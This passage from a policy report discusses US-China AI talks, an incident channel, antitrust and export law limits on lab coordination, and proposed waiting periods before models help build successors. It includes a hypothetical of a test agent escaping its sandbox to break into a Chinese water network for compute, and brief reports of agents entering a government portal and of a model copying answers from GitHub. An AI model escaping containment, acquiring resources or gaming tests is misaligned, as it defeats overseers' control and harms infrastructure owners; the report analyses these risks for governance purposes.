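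The next official talks devoted only to AI came about 20 months into Trump's second term. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a few days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue at that point, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Treasury would lead for the United States, according to Chen (2026), *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Bessent used the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington to press for an incident channel, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI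 tensions*.

The two presidents met in Washington in late September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### The two accounts compared

After the September summit, each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) summarises the Chinese one. The fullest American account of the November AI discussion is a television interview with Bessent, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Global Times (2026) relays the official Chinese account.

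| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November | Who attends and what they can decide |
| Incident channel (September) | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" | What counts as an incident, who answers and how soon notice is due |
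| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" | Which term a joint text would use |
| Testing practice (November) | Before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release | No specific safety mechanism | Whose methods, and in how much detail |
| Military use (November) | Humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI | AI must always remain under human control | Which decisions, and how much human involvement is enough |

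Both accounts include the dialogue and the incident channel, so it is safe to say that the two governments agreed to them. The evidence for the exchange of testing practice is a speech Bessent gave on 10 November, nine days before the leaders met. In the same speech he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was expressing a hope, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit does not describe any safety mechanism that the leaders agreed to, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

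The name for the technology matters less. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese ministry politely said it respected the American wording. The White House uses the term for AI in general, so the two sides probably mean the same systems.

The military pledge is harder to interpret. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own targets after an officer had launched the operation would satisfy the second version but perhaps not the first. The Chinese account contains only Xi's general call for human control. The pledge would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence that both sides made it is weaker. By 28 November neither government had explained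 how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The pledge also concerns how armies use AI and does not limit what labs may build.

### Talks without a slowdown

Trump has said he does not want to slow down AI development. Before he met Xi in September, he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and he had earlier dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. At the summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports.

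On the day Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. He called AI almost entirely good but said its few bad aspects needed great care, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The next day he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

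These statements can be reconciled, because Trump objects to rules that would bind American companies, which a telephone line to Beijing would not do. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. This administration is therefore much more likely to accept a shared warning system than a shared cap on compute.

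Xi sounds more cautious, but he hasn't offered to slow Chinese developers either. Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side will pause alone, and quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that China wants to fit good brakes before setting off. Li also wonders whether the two countries could find a way to control the pace of development together. This is one researcher's view, not an offer from Beijing, but an American who wants to discuss pacing could cite it to show that the idea isn't purely American.

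Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI makes him more willing to approve talks. That gives some support to Anthropic's view that talks go best when the United States is well ahead. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

A less friendly interpretation is that the talks suit Beijing because it can prolong them indefinitely. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a Taiwanese institute for Asia-Pacific studies, said that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but the Chinese foreign ministry gave no details or timetable. A new American chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting, which also gives Beijing an excuse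 for delay.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The State Department announced on 12 November that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not confirmed this at the time, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi was coming (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). Trade will take up much of the meeting, because the presidents still have to settle planned tariff cuts and the future of a truce that expires on 10 January. The most useful result they could plausibly reach on AI is a small one, such as naming the offices that will answer the incident channel or setting a date for technical staff to meet.

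### An American agent in a Chinese network

Suppose an American lab is testing how well a new model can hack, and an agent escapes its sandbox and breaks into the network of a water company in Chengdu, looking for spare computing power. Nobody in Washington ordered this. OpenAI's agents have already entered an Australian government data portal, and a similar accident could involve a government less friendly to the United States.

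The water company might notice first. It would probably alert a Chinese regulator, which would see an intrusion from American servers into a system that supplies drinking water. The foreign ministry, which led the Chinese side in Geneva, would then be the natural office to call Washington. It might not be clear whether the ministry should call the Treasury, whose secretary negotiated the channel, or the National Security Council, which helped run the Geneva talks. The American official who answered would have to ask each frontier developer whether it was missing an agent, and would need engineers who could recognise an agent from the traces it had left.

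If the lab noticed first, it would have to tell its own government before anyone could tell China. Its lawyers might want to wait until they knew more. The published terms of the September agreement concern the two governments and do not require a lab to report anything.

A useful first message would have to cover at least these points:

- which system the agent entered, and when
- whether the lab has stopped it, and whether copies may still be running
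- the network addresses, accounts and software it used, so that Chinese engineers can find and block it
- what it copied or changed
- what task the lab had given it, and that no official had ordered the intrusion.

Chinese officials would find the last point the hardest to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. The technical details would make the denial more credible, since an attacker would lose its access by handing them over. Chinese officials might still suspect that the Americans were giving up one way in to protect another. They would also have reason to hold back information, because confirming what the agent had reached would reveal weaknesses in the water system.

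Christopher LaRoche considered a similar case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* four days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he thought a hotline would be "a step in the right direction", but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In the same article, Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked whether "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the hotline.

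Those gaps would cause delays on the Friday night. Without a definition, a cautious official might decide that a water company in one city was too small a matter for the channel. If the definition covered every escape from a sandbox, officials would soon stop treating the calls as urgent. A call between governments is needed when an agent is inside another country's infrastructure or when its developer cannot stop it, but was not needed when Kimi K3 went to GitHub to copy answers.

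The channel may not have been open. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say in his 10 November speech whether it was working. His reported remarks after Shenzhen did not mention the channel.

Even a well-run channel could do harm, because a government caught carrying out a deliberate attack could blame a runaway agent and use the channel to make that story sound official. The governments could guard against this by expecting evidence with every notice, such as the agent's logs, and giving little weight to assurances without it. A different problem would arise if someone in a third country had started the agent on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model such as Qwen. Alibaba could explain how the model worked but could not switch it off, and neither government would know whom to contact.

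### What labs could attach to the official track

Companies can make the channel more useful without joining the talks. Each lab could name a duty officer who can reach its government at any hour, and agree in advance on a one-page notice covering the five points above. The government would decide whether to pass the notice on, which would protect the lab from the charge that it was dealing privately with a foreign rival. Li, a respectable Chinese source, already proposes a version of this idea, with a mechanism for warning of risks and reporting safety incidents, along with red lines for highly dangerous behaviour.

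Labs would have to accept some risks. A notice sent within an hour will contain mistakes, which the lab may have to correct in front of a regulator. A Chinese lab may fear that admitting an intrusion into an American system will bring sanctions, since Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two governments could reduce that fear by agreeing that prompt notice will count in a lab's favour, though neither could credibly promise to ignore serious damage.

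Officials from both countries could rehearse for an AI accident with staff from companies such as OpenAI and Zhipu. They would work through an invented case and time how long a warning from one lab took to reach an engineer at the other. The logs would be made up, so nobody would have to reveal a model or a real weakness. If the warning stalled for six hours because no one knew which ministry should receive it, the two governments could fix that before a real accident. The exercise would also be easy to repeat after a change of government. That matters because Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen, that there will never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", depends on both men staying in power.

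The exchange Bessent expects could lead to joint testing. Each lab would run the same test of whether an agent stays inside its sandbox, using its own model on its own premises, and the delegations would compare methods and whichever results they had agreed to share. Lab engineers could attend as advisers, which would help avoid another meeting between technical experts and diplomats. Brookings lists open-source models, Chinese access to American models and the chip controls among the issues a dialogue must address. The labs can run a containment test before the governments settle any of these issues, because no chips, weights or model access would cross the border.

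## Keeping within competition law and export law

Rival labs that promise each other to train less or release later may break competition law, which bars competitors from agreeing on how much each will produce. They can compare containment tests without making such promises. An American lab that deals with a Chinese one must also follow both countries' export rules, which cover information as well as goods.

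### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", which means they condemn them without examining their effects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, puts price fixing, market division, bid rigging and limits on output in this category. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies must then show that it also helped competition, perhaps by creating something none of them could make alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

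A court could treat an agreement only to train more slowly as a bare limit on output, and Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would make it lawful. Joint safety research that left each lab to choose its own timetable would probably come under the rule of reason and have a good chance of being upheld. A joint release date deprives customers of a better product for as long as the delay lasts, whereas a shared test does not directly deprive them of anything and lets each lab decide how to respond to the result.

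Safety is hard to use as a defence, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. The labs' most serious reason for slowing down, that racing could kill everyone, might therefore help them least in court, and they would do better to argue that joint testing makes their products more reliable.

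Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the chatbots' developers on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. They say that when rival executives endorsed his proposal, the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

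The plaintiffs will have trouble proving that an agreement existed. Executives praised a proposal in public, but their companies paused separately or announced no pause. The plaintiffs must also prove they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a consumer case against Google because nobody had shown that better search engines would have existed without Google's contracts. AI subscribers would likewise have to show which better models they missed.

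A successful antitrust plaintiff collects three times the loss. As a hypothetical example, if a three-month delay cost each of 10 million subscribers 5 percent of a $20 monthly fee, each would lose $3, and the labs would owe $90 million on a total loss of $30 million. The largest labs could afford that. Their lawyers may worry more about years of litigation over internal documents and about the criminal penalties for per se violations, which include up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret cartels, so they would be unlikely to prosecute a public agreement about safety.

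### Safety talks and limits on pace

OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver, Deccan Chronicle reported. Amodei had just called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support. Both can be right, because Amodei also wanted limits on pace, which could cover compute, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. The talks Lehane described appeared to concern safety cooperation and not a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

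But the waiver Amodei requested was for "certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials consider the easy part. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who oversaw the division in September, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Neither promised to tolerate a joint limit on training. An agency can decline to sue over such a limit, but it cannot create a legal exemption without Congress.

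The law seems to discourage some useful contact. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, says that in-house lawyers often stop researchers from contacting their counterparts. Its authors have a stake in the argument because they helped shape a bill to change this, but they acknowledge that commercial and personal rivalries also keep labs apart.

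The companies were slow to ask for help. In mid-September, Woodward said no lab had requested a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

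### The charge that pacing would create a cartel

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, who does not want a few companies to write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

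The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how the companies could profit from slowing down together. Frontier labs spend enormous sums on training because each fears being overtaken. If they all slowed down, they could spend less without losing their places, while the cost of regulation kept new competitors out. The article compares Amodei's evaluators to the published freight rates that helped railway cartels catch members who secretly undercut the agreed price.

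The profit motive explains some companies' interest in a truce better than others'. Anthropic, already profitable and one of the leading developers, needed a truce less than a lab with growing losses did. But it would still gain from rules that preserved its position, so evidence of Amodei's good intentions does not answer the charge.

The railway comparison is harder to dismiss, because the inspections that would let labs trust each other to slow down could also help enforce a cartel. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a case against casino hotels that had allegedly given private price and occupancy data to the same software company. The appeals court that covers California had rejected a similar case a year earlier, so the law is unsettled. An evaluator who works inside several labs would be safest reporting only whether each lab had kept its promise, and never passing one lab's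 release plans to another.

Critics and courts could judge an agreement by whether it restricts more than its safety purpose requires. Labs that want time to solve a particular safety problem don't need to coordinate prices or divide customers. They could also let new developers join on equal terms and lift the restrictions once they had solved the problem. A cartel would gain much less from an agreement on these terms.

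David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, defends pacing in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* by arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output overall. He also cites the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a limit that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. The doctrine would help labs that delayed a model to finish joint safety work more than labs that agreed only to slow down.

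### Ways to lower the risk

A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department replies with a business review letter stating what it currently intends to do. This process suits a shared test, which the labs can describe precisely in advance, better than an urgent response to an accident, because a review often takes months, according to Just Security. Even with a letter, customers and state governments can still sue.

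General guidance has the same weakness. In 2014, the department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress wrote the protection into law 20 months later. In 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). In September, Woodward said the department was considering whether to update the cybersecurity statement for AI.

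Labs could also slow releases more indirectly, through standards bodies. They could help write a test that a model with strong hacking skills should pass before release, publish it, and each decide whether to adopt it. If the test took three months, releases would slow without the labs agreeing on a date. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the labs should have presented their plans this way instead of talking about a slowdown. American law gives standards organisations some protection from antitrust damages, but not the companies taking part. A test designed mainly to delay products could still expose those companies to antitrust liability.

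A statutory exemption would give the most direct protection. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced one in July 2026, in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies share information about listed AI risks, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that dangerously improves itself. It would also let them jointly delay training or release if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

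Two labs that wanted to hold back a hacking model for 60 days would therefore send a notice before making the agreement. If a customer sued, the labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A few emails about saving money could make that difficult. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says that price-fixing and market division would remain illegal. The bill applies that express warning only to information sharing, so the purpose test would be the main safeguard against abuse of a joint delay.

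The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a delay that is likely to increase the listed risks overall. One of those risks is that China develops AI in a way that seriously threatens American security. An administration that opposes pacing could therefore argue that a slowdown among American labs is dangerous because it helps China.

Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill. At the beginning of December, Congress was still debating what else to add to the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

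Regulation could make an agreement unnecessary. If Congress required every frontier developer to pass an audit before automating more of its research, each lab would slow down by obeying the law. The labs can legally lobby for such a rule together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to government since 1961. Representative Lori Trahan was preparing a bill in November that would require audits of recursive self-improvement, and Amodei published his own principles for legislation that month. Regulation would avoid the need for the antitrust exemption that Ferguson distrusts, but small developers might find the audits expensive, and the law would not cover Chinese labs.

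### Competition law in Europe and China

An American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements, expressly including those that limit production, technical development or investment. Companies can defend such an agreement by showing that it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A safety agreement might meet those conditions, but the companies would have to prove it. If they failed, the European Commission could fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

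The Commission has already fined carmakers for a similar restraint. They had lawfully worked together on technology to reduce emissions, but then agreed not to do better than the law required. The fines came to about $1 billion, according to Clubic. An AI safety standard should therefore set a minimum that any lab may exceed. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that labs would face a similar charge in the United States if they agreed not to deploy safety measures.

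China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict the development of new technology. It allows exceptions for technical progress, common standards and the public interest if consumers benefit and competition survives. The law also applies to agreements made abroad that affect the Chinese market. China's market regulator opened investigations into Nvidia and Google during recent trade disputes, so it might consider more than safety when reviewing an agreement that involves an American lab. Chinese labs would have good reason to seek official approval before agreeing to anything that slowed them down.

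### What the labs may tell each other across the border

The US Export Administration Regulations cover software and unpublished technical information. A lab exports information when it emails a file to Beijing, but it may also do so by showing the file to a Chinese national in California. This is called a deemed export, and it can happen through conversation alone. It counts as an export to the country of the person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, but permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

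Most of the information labs would want to share about safety testing probably doesn't need an export licence, but sending it to a restricted recipient can require one. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations in January 2025. While Zhipu remains listed, an American lab needs a licence to send it almost anything the export regulations cover, including private notes on a failed sandbox.

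US export rules don't cover published information. They also don't cover fundamental research, meaning science whose results researchers ordinarily publish, as long as the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. An American lab could put a containment test on its website for Zhipu to download, but it might need a licence to send Zhipu the same test privately a week earlier. The rules also let companies release ordinary technology to listed firms while developing a standard that they intend to publish. A standards body can therefore reduce the risk under both competition law and export law.

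Access to a model is much less secure. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use. The controls concerned foreign access, but Americans lost the models too, probably because an online service cannot easily verify every user's nationality. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis, and the firm Legion LegalTech sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls after 18 days but reserved the right to reconsider. A lab that promised a foreign partner six months of access could suddenly be unable to provide it.

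Anthropic also has its own ban. Since September 2025, it has refused to serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries where it does not offer its models. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba cannot use Claude. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could use its models to train their own through distillation. Because the ban is company policy, Anthropic could make an exception for safety testing without waiting for Congress.

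Chinese labs face restrictions of their own. China requires licences to export certain technologies, including some in AI, and a company must get preliminary approval before it negotiates seriously with a foreigner. China also requires a security assessment before "important data" leaves the country, a broad category that might include logs of an attack on a water system. A 2021 rule forbids anyone to share information about undisclosed software flaws with foreigners other than the maker of the affected product. China's new AI export controls may add limits. A Chinese engineer who wants to help may therefore have to withhold information that an American colleague could share freely, or risk punishment.

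### Four acts with two kinds of partner

The exposure of an American lab, assuming that no new exemption has passed, would be roughly as follows:

| Act | With an American partner | With a Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an incident report | Low | Low if published; higher if private, and a listed partner requires a licence |
| Exchanging test methods | Low | Low if published or part of a public standard; moderate otherwise |
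| Lending a model for testing | Low to moderate | High |
| Agreeing a training delay | High | High |

Suppose a lab wants to share a report about an agent that escaped through a flaw in a package server. The lab can tell another American developer how the agent escaped, how to detect it and how to fix the flaw. If the accident will delay the lab's next model until March, the report should leave that out, because the rival could use it to plan its own release. With a Chinese partner, the lab could publish the main facts and leave urgent private details to the government channel. It would also have to remove customer data and details of any undisclosed flaw that attackers could exploit.

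Two American labs could agree on how to measure whether an agent stays in its sandbox and still decide separately what to do about a model that fails. The method would usually be safe to publish for a Chinese lab to use. But someone might learn how to cause harm from the questions and answers in a test for biological weapons, so a lab would need to consult an export lawyer before sharing those privately with any foreigner.

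American labs have already lent each other models for testing. A contract can forbid the tester to train on the results or pass them to its product team, and the owner can keep the weights on its own servers. A Chinese tester could use the access for distillation, and the American government could block the access, as it did in June. Instead of borrowing the model, a Chinese lab could send its test to an American evaluator, who would run it and publish the score. American labs don't need to borrow most Chinese models, since they can download the weights.

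**Agreeing a training delay.** A promise to delay training until March contains hardly any technology, so even with a Chinese partner, the main obstacle is competition law rather than export law. If the delay affected American customers, the American lab could face the same kind of lawsuit as for an agreement with OpenAI or Google. The Schiff–Banks bill might not help, because it takes its definition of eligible parties from a cybersecurity law that excludes entities directed and controlled by foreign governments. That could rule out a state-backed institute such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, though a private company such as DeepSeek would have a better claim to qualify.

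Both sides would be legally safer if their governments ordered the slowdown. In 2021 an American appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin makers out of respect for Chinese law, which it found had required them to coordinate. A Chinese lab that slowed down on Beijing's orders might use the same defence, but its American partner would need an American law or order. Without one, the American lab could still announce its own pause and give its reasons. Publicly offering to pause if a named rival did too would be riskier, because the FTC can treat even an unanswered invitation to collude as unlawful.

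## Writing terms that both sides could sign

Most leading developers in the United States and China have already signed safety promises, but not the same ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign there. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

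In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the wording is identical.

### What the developers promised and whether they complied

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
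|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets the point at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" | Not a central feature |
| Testing | Red-teaming, and risk assessment at every stage of a model's life | Red-teaming to find severe threats |
| When a model passes a threshold | The company does not develop or deploy it unless safeguards bring the risk back down | Not a central feature |
| Publication | A safety framework, with details of the thresholds due by the French summit in early 2025 | Openness about what models can do and where they fall short |
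| Other duties | Outside advice on setting the thresholds | Security for data and critical infrastructure, and safety measures for open-source projects |

Red-teaming means attacking one's own model to find out what harm it could do. Both groups of companies promised to do this, so a joint agreement could start with red-teaming. They differ most on what a company should do after a bad result. Singer suggests that Beijing avoided red lines because it wanted to show support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies.

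But the Chinese promises may carry more official weight. The industry alliance behind them works under a government ministry, and its recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

The Seoul companies did not agree on a common definition of intolerable risk, as Tech Monitor points out. An outsider can therefore check whether a company published a framework, but not whether its thresholds are as strict as a rival's. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks by September 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Zhipu's non-binding framework with Concordia AI appeared only in 2026.

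The promise to hold back a dangerous model has fared worse. According to the law firm Freshfields's summary, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The summary mentions no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up, but OpenAI added one to its safety rules in 2025 and Anthropic did in 2026. Neither company necessarily broke its promise, because each sets its own thresholds and can change them.

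Anthropic had already changed an earlier promise. In 2023 it said that before it reached the risk level called ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and the warning signs for it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had defined ASL-4 only in broad terms, without detailed tests for the warning signs. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise. A rival that relies on a company's published policy would want a right to be notified before the company changes it.

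There is less evidence on the Chinese signatories. Anthropic found that few leading Chinese labs had published safety test results, which suggests that many did little about openness, though Anthropic competes with them. The clearest sign of a Chinese company acting on a risk threshold is Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3.

### Seven possible terms

Rivals could agree on much more than the Seoul and Chinese commitments contain. These are the main options, from least to most demanding:

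| Term | What it would prevent | Cost to American labs | Cost to Chinese labs | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Officials mistaking an accident for an attack; the same accident at another lab | Embarrassment and lawsuits | Embarrassment and perhaps sanctions | Whether an event fits the definition, and how quickly the lab reported it |
| Shared test methods | A lab missing a danger that a rival knows how to find | Some know-how | Some know-how, and export paperwork | Whether two labs get the same result for the same model |
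| Common red lines | Use of models with abilities that both sides consider intolerable | A product they cannot sell | Weights they cannot publish | The dangerous ability itself |
| Waiting period | A new model speeding up work on its successor before anyone has studied it | Part of their lead | Little or much, depending on which models must wait | When training ended and what the lab has used the model for since |
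| Capability limit | Models that people cannot monitor | Their lead, if they have to stop while China catches up | Little until they reach the limit | A score that is comparable across labs |
| Cap on training compute | Very large training runs | Most of the value of having more chips | The chance to catch up by training larger models | The FLOP used in each run, and where the chips are |
| Halt | Any further growth in capability | Future products and the investment that depends on them | The same, and for some start-ups their survival | All large training runs and much research |

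A sceptical developer can sign some of these terms without agreeing that disaster is near. The Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. A developer that thinks its models will never help anyone build a biological weapon would expect to give up nothing by promising to stop if one does.

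Shared tests and red lines could build on existing work. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, according to Digital Trends. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A red line such as "no help with biological weapons" still needs a test and a passing score before two labs can tell whether they are obeying the same rule.

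None of the first three terms would slow down a developer whose models pass the tests, and a waiting period is the mildest term that would. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on self-improvement for global talks in September.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei thinks today's models cannot build their successors without people but may be able to soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

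Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Safety work is exempt, and the company says it may lengthen the wait.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much these waits might achieve. Suppose a lab starts with a model it is already allowed to use, needs 180 days of research to build the next one, and finds that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. During a wait, the lab keeps using the best model whose wait has ended.

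| Wait | Day on which the fifth new model is ready |
|---|---|
| None | 469 |
| 14 days | 488 |
| 60 days | 547 |
| 90 days | 577 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the fifth model by less than three weeks, because research continues during the wait. Amodei's proposal would delay it by about 11 to 15 weeks. With no wait, the gaps between models would shrink so quickly that, in theory, the lab would build infinitely many by day 540. Any wait prevents this, because a new model can't do research until the wait ends. The rule is therefore better at preventing runaway progress than at slowing steady progress. A 14-day wait also gives people little time to study a model before it starts work.

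The hardest question for an agreement with China is which models developers must wait to use. If the rule covers only models that advance the world frontier, a Chinese lab six months behind would almost never have to wait, and the US government would object. If it covers any model much better than its own developer's previous best, both sides would have to wait, but the Chinese lab would lose time it wanted for catching up. The rule would also have to cover models from other developers. Otherwise, a lab waiting to use its own model could do the research with a rival's newly published one.

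In the same essay, Amodei also backed three bills to tighten export controls. The bills include an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China, and OpenAI supports them too, The Business Times reports. A Chinese lab might consider 60 days reasonable and still reject that term from companies that are lobbying to cut off its chips.

### A limit on capability

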